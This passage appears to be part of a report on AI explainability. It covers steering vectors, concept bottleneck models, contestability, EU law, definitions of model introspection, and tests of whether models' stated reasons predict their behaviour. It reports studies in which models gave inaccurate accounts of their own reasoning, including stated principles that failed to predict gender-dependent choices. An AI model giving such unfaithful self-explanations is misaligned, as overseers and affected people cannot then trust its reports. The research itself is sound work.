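Steering vectors raise the same issue. A vector can represent a concept that researchers have found inside the model, so steering seems like the natural way to turn an explanation into control. The obvious alternative is to ask the model for the desired behavior in a prompt.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to detect whether a text contained a concept and, in a separate task, make the model include the concept in its answers. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. This penalizes text that mentions the concept constantly but makes no sense, which strong steering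 along a concept vector easily produces.

Prompting beat every existing steering method at controlling the answers. Simple methods based on activations, including the difference between two averages that Tripathy and Buckmann used, were best at detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. So the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best way to produce it, at least in these fairly small models.

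Later work has narrowed the gap. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained steering vectors on preferences between answers, using Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. Prompting was still better at introducing a concept, but when the goal was to suppress one, the trained interventions withstood attacks that defeated prompting. A user can write messages that counter the model's instructions but has no access to a vector that the operator adds to the activations. Which method gives more control therefore depends on whose control is at stake and whether anyone is trying to undo it.

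### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is meant to be explainable and controllable from the start, unlike the networks that the techniques above try to control. In the version introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), one network reads the raw input x and estimates a list of concepts that people chose beforehand, c = g(x). A second model, usually a simple one, makes the prediction from those concepts alone, y = f(c). The concepts included bone spurs and joint narrowing for X-rays of arthritic knees, and wing colour and beak shape for photographs of birds. Accuracy on these tasks was close to that of ordinary networks, but people must label the concepts in the training data as well as the final answers.

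To see how a correction works, put the earlier loan scorecard on top of a network that reads bank statements. The network gives each of the three features a value between 0 and 1, and the lender approves if

2P + D + J ≥ 2.5,

where P stands for no missed payments, D for low debt and J for a steady job. (With plain 0s and 1s, this gives the same decisions as the original threshold of 3.) Suppose the network reads an applicant's file as P = 0.2, D = 0.9 and J = 0.9. The total is 2.2, and the answer is no. The explanation is that the network believes she missed a payment. If a loan officer knows that the bank made an error, the officer can set P to 1. The total becomes 3.8 and the decision changes. The number that explained the refusal is also the control point for reversing it.

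This depends on the concept values meaning only what their labels say. Suppose the network gives two applicants the same description: no missed payments, low debt, no steady job. The first applicant's values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, which give 2.75 and approval. The second's are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05, which give 2.45 and refusal. If both have the same debts, and the network has learned to give 0.6 for low debt to people from a certain district because this improves its predictions, then the second applicant is refused because of their district, through a value labelled "low debt". *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found leakage of this kind, in which concept values carry information about the answer beyond the concepts themselves.

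Leakage damages control as well as explanation. An officer who corrects D from 0.6 to 1 also deletes any other information the value carried, so a true correction can make the prediction less accurate. Rounding every concept to yes or no prevents leakage through intermediate values, but it also discards legitimate uncertainty, and it reduces accuracy if the chosen concepts leave out something important. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) also reported that the parts of an image a network used to estimate a concept often had no sensible connection to it, so a model might be right about a bird's beak without using the part of the image that shows the beak.

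Another approach is to extract concepts from a trained model instead of choosing them in advance. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It named each concept after the word with the closest representation, then trained a simple classifier on the concepts. This removes the need for labelled concepts and makes the list less likely to omit something the network relies on. But the names are guesses and the features behind them may not be stable, so a user who corrects "beak" may be changing a feature for something that only resembles a beak.

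### Explanations that people can act on

Most people affected by a decision will never edit the model's concepts or weights, but they can change their own data or behaviour. An explanation therefore gives them control if it shows which change would alter the result.

*User-Controllable Recommendation via Counterfactual Retrospective and Prospective Explanations* (Tan, Ge and colleagues, 2023) presents a recommender system built around this idea. Next to a suggested video, the user sees which past actions led to it and can revoke them. The system can also describe how liking a video now would change later suggestions. To explain a suggestion, an algorithm searches for a small set of past actions whose deletion would remove it. Checking every set would take too long, since a history of just 20 actions has more than a million subsets. One version of the algorithm instead deletes the action whose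 removal does most to eliminate the suggestion, then the next, until the suggestion is gone.

Tan and colleagues measure control in two ways. Complexity is the share of the user's history that has to go:

complexity = actions removed / actions in the history.

Accuracy compares the set of items that disappeared, G, with the set the user wanted to be rid of, W:

accuracy = |G ∩ W| / |G ∪ W|.

If a user deletes 2 of 20 actions to remove one video, and two other videos disappear as well, complexity is 0.1 and accuracy is 1/3. Accuracy is useful because it reflects unintended changes, which a demonstration of control misses if it reports only whether the target behaviour changed. Steering a mortgage model towards fairness would be little use if it also disrupted how the model uses credit scores.

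An explanation found this way is correct about what would happen without those actions, because the algorithm has rerun the recommender with them removed. It doesn't describe the recommender's internal computation, but the user doesn't need that for their purpose.

*Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues, 2025) describes a Belgian project to design a learning-platform page where teenagers could set the difficulty of their next exercises. The team tested charts explaining why the system had chosen an exercise, and what-if charts showing how the pupil's mastery would change. In the first round of sessions, all six pupils initially found the "why" chart unclear, and one wrongly concluded that the system was comparing them with other learners. Teachers found it more useful. Pupils responded better to the what-if chart, and some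 found it motivating to see a goal. These were small qualitative studies, with six pupils in each of two rounds, so they are better evidence about the design than about teenagers in general. Ooge and colleagues also cite the view that explanation and control are "two sides of the same coin", since using a control teaches people how a system behaves, and seeing how it works can make them want to correct it. This fairly describes how each can encourage the other, but in this project the pupils preferred the explanation tied to what they could do next.

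Sometimes a decision is wrong, and the people it affects should not have to change their behaviour. Contestability is the ability of people, including those affected, to challenge a decision. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design about how contestability relates to explainability. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision, then considered a fictional person flagged by the French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm. They distinguished challenges in court from those outside it, and individual challenges from collective ones.

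Explanation usually comes first, because it is hard to dispute a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. But a challenge gives the person a say only over the decision, not over the model, so if the welfare agency withdraws one accusation, the algorithm may flag the same person again next month. Several people with the same complaint stand a better chance of changing the system. Schmude and colleagues also report the experts' view that neither explanation nor contestation is effective if the policy behind the system reflects values that conflict with those of trustworthy AI. An applicant could receive an accurate explanation of an unfair rule and still lose the appeal because the agency applied the rule correctly.

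### Separate duties in European law

European law covers explanation and control in different articles, which place duties on different people. The two most relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, and the AI Act of 2024, which puts extra requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case that began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a description of how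 different data would have changed the result might be. Tan and colleagues' recommender provides much the same kind of explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR adds limited control by letting people obtain human intervention and contest such decisions.

Article 86 of the AI Act, in the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Article 86*, covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone who considers that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can require the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That wording does not require an explanation of the model's internal computation.

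Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 therefore requires a kind of explanation, but for the overseer. A lender could give its staff a good dashboard and an override button and still send applicants letters that didn't explain its decisions. It could also send clear letters about decisions that its staff had no power to reverse.

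In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the Act, so the dates differ too.

| Provision | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Information for the person about the logic of an automated decision | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Applies |
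| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Start date has passed, but its reach is uncertain |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design for effective human oversight | Begins on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Credit assessment is among the listed uses, as the National Law Review notes, so the oversight duty for loan systems is still a year away. The postponement does not affect Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Under the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, Article 86 applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026.

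It is less clear whether the right helps anyone yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and most of the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. The European Union also kept an amended clause under which the Act applies to operators of systems marketed before the postponed rules begin only if the design changes significantly after that date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the clause could also cover Article 86, and a bank that bought its loan model in 2026 might not have to explain its decisions under the Act until someone redesigned the model. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, published by Tech Policy Press before the amendment passed, had already described the lack of retroactive effect as a structural gap. For now, someone whose loan application was refused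 by a machine has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR, provided that no human played a real part in the decision.

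## What understanding one's own logic could mean

A lender that has to explain why it refused a loan could ask the language model that made the decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the one shows that such an answer can be wrong, but it doesn't show what a good answer would require. People who say that a model understands its own logic may mean any of five things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
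|---|---|
| The model predicts its own behaviour | Its forecasts match what it later does |
| Its report of the state or process behind the behaviour is accurate | Independent knowledge of what happened inside the model |
| The state causes the report | The report changes when researchers change the state |
| The model has privileged access to the state | It does better than an outsider with the same evidence |
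| The report rests on a second-order representation, an internal state that is about another internal state | Behaviour and internal structure that a simpler mechanism can't explain |

Each claim adds a requirement to those above it, but a system can meet a later requirement and fail an earlier one. For example, a thermometer with its scale printed upside down gives readings that depend on the temperature but are nearly always wrong.

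Predicting behaviour is very different from describing what produces it. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy introspection" for a model's knowledge of its own behaviour. A model's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that word a comes next after the text s. A model has policy introspection about a property f, such as the second word of its next reply, if it can work out f(π, s) directly, without first writing its answer and reading it. "Mechanistic introspection" concerns f(θ, π, s), where θ stands for the model's weights, so it also covers activations and circuits. Haiku could presumably have predicted that it would answer 95, but it still gave the wrong account of how it reached that answer.

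A self-description may also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because training taught it to. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) gives a human parallel: someone who has read that people generally use a certain mental shortcut may correctly guess that they are using it now, without noticing themselves use it. A confabulation, meaning a self-report that sounds sincere but comes from general knowledge instead of from the process it describes, can therefore be true.

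### Whether the state causes the report

The obvious test of a self-report is to change the state it describes and see whether the report changes too. Suppose researchers train a model on examples of risky choices, and it afterwards describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have created a tendency to take risks, which then caused the description. But the examples may instead have taught the model the description directly, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. Their remedy is to find an intervention that changes the state but couldn't plausibly produce a correct report by any other route. Whether an intervention meets this standard is usually a matter of judgement, because none available is precise enough to guarantee it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of a model to report internal signals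 produced a bypass, and that intervening during training reduced it.

Another approach is to look inside the model for a common source. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to choose products for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had five randomly generated preference weights that the training text never stated. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and very little about its price. Because the weights were random, the model could not guess them from common sense.

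The team inferred the model's weights from its choices and, in separate conversations, asked it to state them. At an early checkpoint, the inferred weights already correlated well with the intended ones (0.82, where 1 is perfect), but the stated weights correlated only weakly with the inferred ones (0.25). At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

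The team then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and estimated how much each part of a small trained add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the inaccurate reporters, choosing depended most on layer 49 and reporting on layer 38. In the accurate ones, both depended most on layer 38. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. One would expect this difference if a single stored preference drives both the choice and the report in accurate reporters, so it is fairly good evidence for the causal claim in this narrow setting. It doesn't show that the model observes its own choosing, because the report describes a lasting preference that the model could state without making any choice.

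### What an outsider could have worked out

People can know that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from their faces, words or a measurement. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use this example to explain privileged access, and define a strict form of it for language models. The model must be able to recover a fact that its internal states encode but that an observer couldn't reliably recover from its input and output alone. By this standard, a correct statement that 36 + 59 involves a carry wouldn't be evidence of privileged access, since anyone can see that from the digits. If Haiku had said that it combined a rough sum with an exact last digit, that would have been much stronger evidence, provided that it hadn't read about Anthropic's findings in training.

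In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) let the outsider use more than the text. They count a process as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. They limit the computation because an outsider with enough of it might recover almost anything. But if someone invents a probe that needs less computation, a model may no longer count as introspecting, even though nothing about it has changed. That would be a serious flaw in a theory of what introspection is, but it matters less here because Song and colleagues want to identify when asking a model is more useful than examining it from outside.

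They developed this definition in reply to Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, who had proposed a "lightweight" one. On the lightweight account, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. Their main example is sampling temperature, a setting T by which the surrounding program divides the model's scores before turning them into probabilities. The probability of picking the higher-scoring of two tokens, which was 1/(1 + e^(−M)) for a margin of M, becomes

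1/(1 + e^(−M/T)).

With M = 2, this gives 98 per cent at T = 0.5 and 79 per cent at T = 1.5, so a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common. The program applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, so the model can detect it only from the resulting words.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". This counts as introspection under the lightweight account because the temperature shaped the sentence, which led to the answer. In another example, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times". This does not count, because the claim most plausibly came from imitating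 human writers. Comșa and Shanahan gave these examples as illustrations and did not measure how often the temperature reports were right.

Song and colleagues object that the account would also cover a person who sleeps while someone takes their temperature, then wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly announces a fever. They tested four GPT and Gemini models at 21 temperature settings from 0 to 2, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models judging their own temperature did no better than other models that had only the prompt and the sentence, and neither group did better than chance.

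The poor accuracy means that these reports would fail the lightweight test too, at least as a general ability. It does not settle the conceptual dispute, because a more accurate model might still have relied on evidence that anyone could use. One possible advantage a model has over outsiders is that its activations contain its own predictions for each next word, so it could in principle detect that it keeps writing words it had rated unlikely. Nothing in the results suggests that these models did so. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* traces the difficulty to the phrase "causal process", because the lightweight account is plausible only once someone specifies which processes count.

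### The self-versus-other test

Song and colleagues' second study uses a self-versus-other test. Researchers measure how well a model predicts or explains itself, then give a second model the same information and measure how well it predicts or explains the first. If the first model does better, it may be using something that the second lacks.

Comparing how well two models predict one model's choices isn't enough to show privileged access, because some models are better predictors of everything. Suppose model A predicts its own choices correctly 70 per cent of the time, and model B predicts A's choices correctly 60 per cent of the time. If A also predicts B's choices correctly 72 per cent of the time, while B predicts its own correctly 65 per cent of the time, most of A's lead comes from general skill. Averaged over both models, self-prediction is correct 67.5 per cent of the time and prediction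 of the other model 66 per cent, so the advantage of self-prediction is 1.5 points.

Researchers have got different results from this test. Naphade and colleagues asked models to predict things such as a particular word in their next reply, or the side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021).

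Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, added stricter controls. They asked 12 models to predict how often they would show particular behaviours in nine sets of tests. One set covered how often a model would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, for each of many school and university subjects. Even when a model was given the exact test questions, its predictions correlated only weakly with its behaviour (0.24). Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated about as well (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated better (0.35). Each model's predictions about itself matched its own behaviour hardly any better than they matched other models' behaviour. A single model's apparent self-knowledge may therefore be a reasonable theory of how AI assistants behave.

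Both results may be right. When asked for its next few words, a network can come close to computing the reply itself, but no single run can produce an average rate over dozens of situations. This also limits what a positive result means, because a model may predict its behaviour by simulating its own computation, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. This is how they interpret Binder and colleagues' finding that models trained to predict themselves can outperform other models trained on the same record. Such a model has privileged access, because no other model can run that exact computation. But it needn't represent anything about itself, just as a person needn't know how flexible they are to find out whether they can touch their toes by trying.

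### States about other states

Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write the word "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because that word is now the most likely. The report is accurate, and the stimulation caused it. Lindsey does not count this as introspective awareness, because the model doesn't recognize its state until it has written the word. He requires the report to come from a representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about love". In his own experiments, he injected concepts into Claude models and asked whether anything unusual was present, since a tendency to write "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes". The models sometimes noticed the concepts. He regards this as indirect evidence of such representations and says that he has not demonstrated them.

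Singh and colleagues set the same requirement and explain why privileged access can't replace it. Every computation in a language model uses hidden states. A model that classifies a film review as positive reads out such a state, but nobody concludes it is introspecting on its representation of the review.

Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. Suppose ordinary activations have lengths between 90 and 110 and the threshold is 130. Adding a vector of length 100 at right angles to an activation of length 100 gives a length of √(100² + 100²), about 141, so the rule prints the message. The message is correct, the alteration caused it, and an observer who saw only the text could not have produced it. According to Singh and colleagues, the rule still doesn't monitor the state as such.

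They contrast this with a reflective computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for instance by comparing a credit score of 640 with a minimum of 660. A reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. It could find that it holds a variable called "minimum", that the variable is a number, and that a particular line of code compares it with the score. The question for language models is whether they only use their hidden states or also represent them, as a reflective program represents its variables.

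The contrast is clear at the extremes but harder to apply in between. Under the common philosophical test of information and use, the threshold rule may already contain a crude representation of "altered", because its flag carries information about the activation and the program uses that flag to print a message. Singh and colleagues reply that one state isn't about another merely because it varies with it, but that leaves open how much more is needed. In practice they look for a separate mechanism that researchers could disrupt without disrupting the task itself, and for experiments in which the simple and the reflective explanation predict different answers. They treat separability as a sign of second-order representation, not as its definition. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues from internal evidence of this general kind that the model it examined processes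 information about its state, and regulates whether to express it, before answering. Someone who holds the stricter view could accept that finding and still ask whether anything in the process is about the state.

### How the definitions compare

The four main definitions draw the line at different places on the ladder. None of them makes self-prediction a condition.

| Definition | Accuracy | State causes report | Privileged access | Second-order representation |
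|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Required | Required, but the link may run through the model's own text | Not required | Not required |
| Song and colleagues | More reliable than an outsider's method | Not a separate condition | Required, at equal or lower computational cost | Not required |
| Lindsey | Required | Required ("grounding") | Partly: the link may not run through earlier outputs ("internality") | Required ("metacognitive representation") |
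| Singh and colleagues | Not a separate condition | Report must depend on internal states | Required: the input alone must not be enough | Required |

Lindsey's internality condition falls short of privileged access. It rules out a model that infers from its own earlier answers that something is wrong with it, but not one that infers its state from the user's prompt. *Introspection in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the condition is too strict in another respect. Once a model has written anything, it is hard to tell direct knowledge from inference, so in practice the condition confines introspection to a single pass through the network, whereas people can examine their thoughts for as long as they like. The post concludes that the difficulty of telling the two apart is a measurement problem that researchers shouldn't build into the concept of introspection.

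Much of the disagreement goes back to older theories of human self-knowledge, which Singh and colleagues sort into two families. Inner-sense theories hold that people perceive their own mental states through something like an internal scanner, while higher-order-thought theories hold that people know a state by having a thought about it. Both involve second-order representation. The philosopher Alex Byrne defends a "transparent" procedure, in which a person learns whether they believe it will rain by considering the weather, not by looking inward. Peter Carruthers argues that people infer their own mental states in the same way they infer those of others. If Carruthers is right, Gemini used the right kind of process when it tried to judge its temperature from its own sentence, but carried it out badly. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that inferential introspection is easier to achieve, and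 they criticize only claims that models inspect their hidden states.

Some philosophers think the whole ladder leaves out the subject. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection needs a lasting subject, but a chatbot's conversation is a series of separate processing events linked by a written record. She also argues that people can be wrong about whether they are hungry but not about whose hunger they feel, whereas a model that judges sampling temperature from a text can sensibly ask whether the text is its own. She adds that if self-monitoring were enough for introspection, many systems that plainly don't introspect would qualify.

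Her point about whose state it is works well against the temperature case, but less well against a report based directly on current activations, because a model ordinarily has access only to its own. The argument about a lasting subject is harder to answer by experiment, though she concedes that some people will accept a subject that exists for only one pass. None of these definitions settles whether a system is conscious, since it could meet all of them without having any experience, or have experiences that it can't report.

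### Whether people meet the standard

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In its best-known study, shoppers compared stockings laid out in a row and chose the rightmost about four times as often as the leftmost. They said they had chosen by the quality of the fabric and denied that position had influenced them.

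In another study, in effect a self-versus-other test, Nisbett and Wilson measured whether lists of words changed people's answers to later questions. They then asked those people which words had influenced them and asked outsiders to guess. The outsiders' guesses matched what the participants believed about themselves, but neither matched the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses using theories about what usually causes such responses. Haiku seems to have done the same when it said it carried the one.

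Critics dispute how much these studies show. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review of earlier research selective, and argues that comparing participants' answers with observers' answers is a confounded test of access to one's own cognitive processes. This seems right in general, since two people can reach the same conclusion by different routes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might know that she was thinking about the fabric but have no way of knowing that the position of the stockings had made it seem better.

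Experiments on choice blindness avoid part of this difficulty because they concern the choice itself rather than a hidden influence on it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, they used a concealed second card to hand over the rejected face, then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants often failed to notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The British Psychological Society reports that these reasons did not differ from ordinary ones in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. When the researchers later repeated the experiment with jam and tea, people detected no more than a third of the switches.

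People therefore meet the stricter standards for some things but not others. They have privileged access to their hunger, and often to their current thoughts, but are much less reliable about why they chose something. Denying that a machine can introspect because it misdescribes the causes of its decisions would be unfair unless one said the same of people. But fairness isn't the main concern of a lender or safety researcher who wants to rely on a model's report instead of checking by other means. For them, human confabulation is a reason to distrust human explanations too.

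### Reporting a rule and understanding it

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using several hundred if-then rules. A doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would print the relevant rules in English. These reports were accurate and causally tied to the reasoning, because the program generated them from its record of the rules it had applied. That record was about the program's own steps, so MYCIN had a simple kind of second-order representation. Whether it had privileged access depends on whether the outsider may also read the record.

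Few people would say that MYCIN understood its logic. One of its rules advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can stain developing teeth, but the rule did not include that reason. The program could print the rule but had no way to work out its purpose or when a doctor might sensibly break it. The ladder therefore measures the quality of a report and its connection to the process, and a system can do well on both with very little understanding.

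Understanding also seems to require that a system can use its description to answer new questions. Reciting the two paths from Anthropic's paper would not be enough. If Haiku understood how it adds, it could predict its own mistakes. For example, if its rough sum for 36 + 59 came out near 102 instead of 92, combining this with the correct last digit would give 105, whereas a child who forgets to carry gets 85. A model that could explain why it might answer 105, and could tell when it was likely to make that kind of mistake, would know something useful about its own method.

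Conversely, a system could have information about its own workings that it can't report. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that language models can contain information about their own errors, and sometimes use it, even though it isn't available to them when they assess themselves. The way Haiku adds numbers may be an example.

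## Whether a model's stated reasons predict what it does

A lender can test a language model's stated reasons without looking inside the model. Suppose the model refuses a loan and, when asked why, cites a missed payment. The lender can resubmit the application with a clean payment record. If the missed payment was the cause, the model should now approve the loan. The lender can also restore the missed payment and change something the model called irrelevant, such as the applicant's address. The decision should then stay the same. Researchers call these altered inputs counterfactuals.

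The test can miss a factor that counted. If an applicant has a missed payment and heavy debts, and either would be enough for a refusal, removing one won't change the decision. Language models also answer partly at random, so a single changed answer proves little. Researchers have to ask many times with and without the factor and compare the refusal rates.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied the test to a mistake by the model Gemma-3-27B. A short program contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the names were changed to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error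 in only 1 of 30 responses. Changing just one name also removed most of the errors. Deleting the rest of the program made almost no difference, and adding a comment that explained what the two numbers did helped only a little.

That explanation came from a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments on Gemma. It is much harder for a model to explain its own answer without experiments.

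### Simulatability gain

Many explanations mention several factors, and checking each one separately misses how they combine. *Self-CTRL* (2026) takes the broader view that an explanation is useful if it helps an outsider predict what the model will do on related inputs. Its example is a model that refuses all requests containing the word "bomb" and no others. This would be a poor policy, but someone who knew it could predict which harmless requests the model would refuse and which dangerous ones it would accept.

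The usual measure is

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it,

where accuracy is the share of the model's answers that the outsider predicts correctly.

Suppose a model refuses a loan, and an observer has to predict its decisions on ten altered versions of the application. Knowing only the original application and the refusal, she gets six right. She then reads the model's explanation, that the applicant's debts were too high, and predicts again. She corrects three of her four mistakes but gets one wrong that she had right before, because the model's decision also depends on something the explanation left out. She now has eight right, so the gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The most she could have gained was 0.4, so the normalised gain is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Both figures measure only the net change, so an explanation that corrected two mistakes and caused none would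 get the same score, although a lender might much prefer it.

### Predictions about patients, employees and incomes

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the normalised version and measured it for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records about people. The models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the seventh, Moral Machines, they had to choose which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

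The counterfactuals for the six tables were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. This avoided impossible cases that an earlier method had produced, such as a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. Five language models acted as predictors on 7,000 pairs of questions. They saw the original question and answer and predicted the answer to the second question, both with and without the explanation.

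Explanations from all 18 models improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no such trend.

Without an explanation, the predictors too often expected a small change in the record to change the answer. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39 per cent of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and in 20 per cent with the explanation. The size of the gain depends partly on who reads the explanation. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points, while the others gained 11 or 12. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern with older models and yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. Explanations raised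 a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger judge's by about 15. They helped human readers too. But on one type of question, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 40.5 per cent, which is worse than chance, apparently because judges could decline to guess. Explanations may therefore have raised accuracy partly by making judges more willing to answer.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6 to 9 per cent for the larger and proprietary ones. The label is a little strong, since it can apply even when all five predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation. Some failures occurred because a model answered the same question inconsistently, but this accounted for only a minority of the shortfall in the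 two models the team checked.

A model's stated reason sometimes fails to predict what it does. In one dilemma, a car could either hit a barrier, killing its four male passengers, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing against the light. Mayne and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier, saying that a car should not actively swerve into people. When the sexes were swapped, both chose to swerve. Moral Machines had the lowest normalised gain of the seven datasets, averaging 6 per cent, and every Gemma model's explanations made predictions worse on that dataset.

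The income data give little evidence that models hide their social biases. Explanations were no more likely to mislead when the second record differed in race, sex or age, but they were 1.6 times as likely to mislead when it differed in education. In one of the individual exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a White manager who had never married and a low one for a Black manager who was divorced but otherwise identical. Its explanation of the first answer mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because the two records differed in both, we can't tell which one affected the prediction.

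A model's own explanations helped a predictor more than another model's did. The team replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, and the models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasised her low pay for her age and education. When her record was changed to show a longer tenure and a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not, as a predictor would expect from their own explanations.

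Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The difference seems real, but most of the benefit didn't depend on such access. The GPT-5 models' own explanations achieved a normalised gain of 35.9 per cent, compared with 31.7 per cent for substitutes written by outsiders. Across the five families, the substitutes delivered between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit. The rest needn't come from introspection either. A model that generally treats short tenure as a warning sign will probably mention tenure if it simply judges the case again.

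### Unexpected behaviour on ordinary prompts

When a decision is based on a record with about ten fields, an explanation can draw on only about ten things, but real conversations are less structured. In an August 2026 study, Karvonen and colleagues took most of their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They collected 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model looked for something unexpected that happened in at least 30 per cent of them. In one case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" had caused a model to turn a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted".

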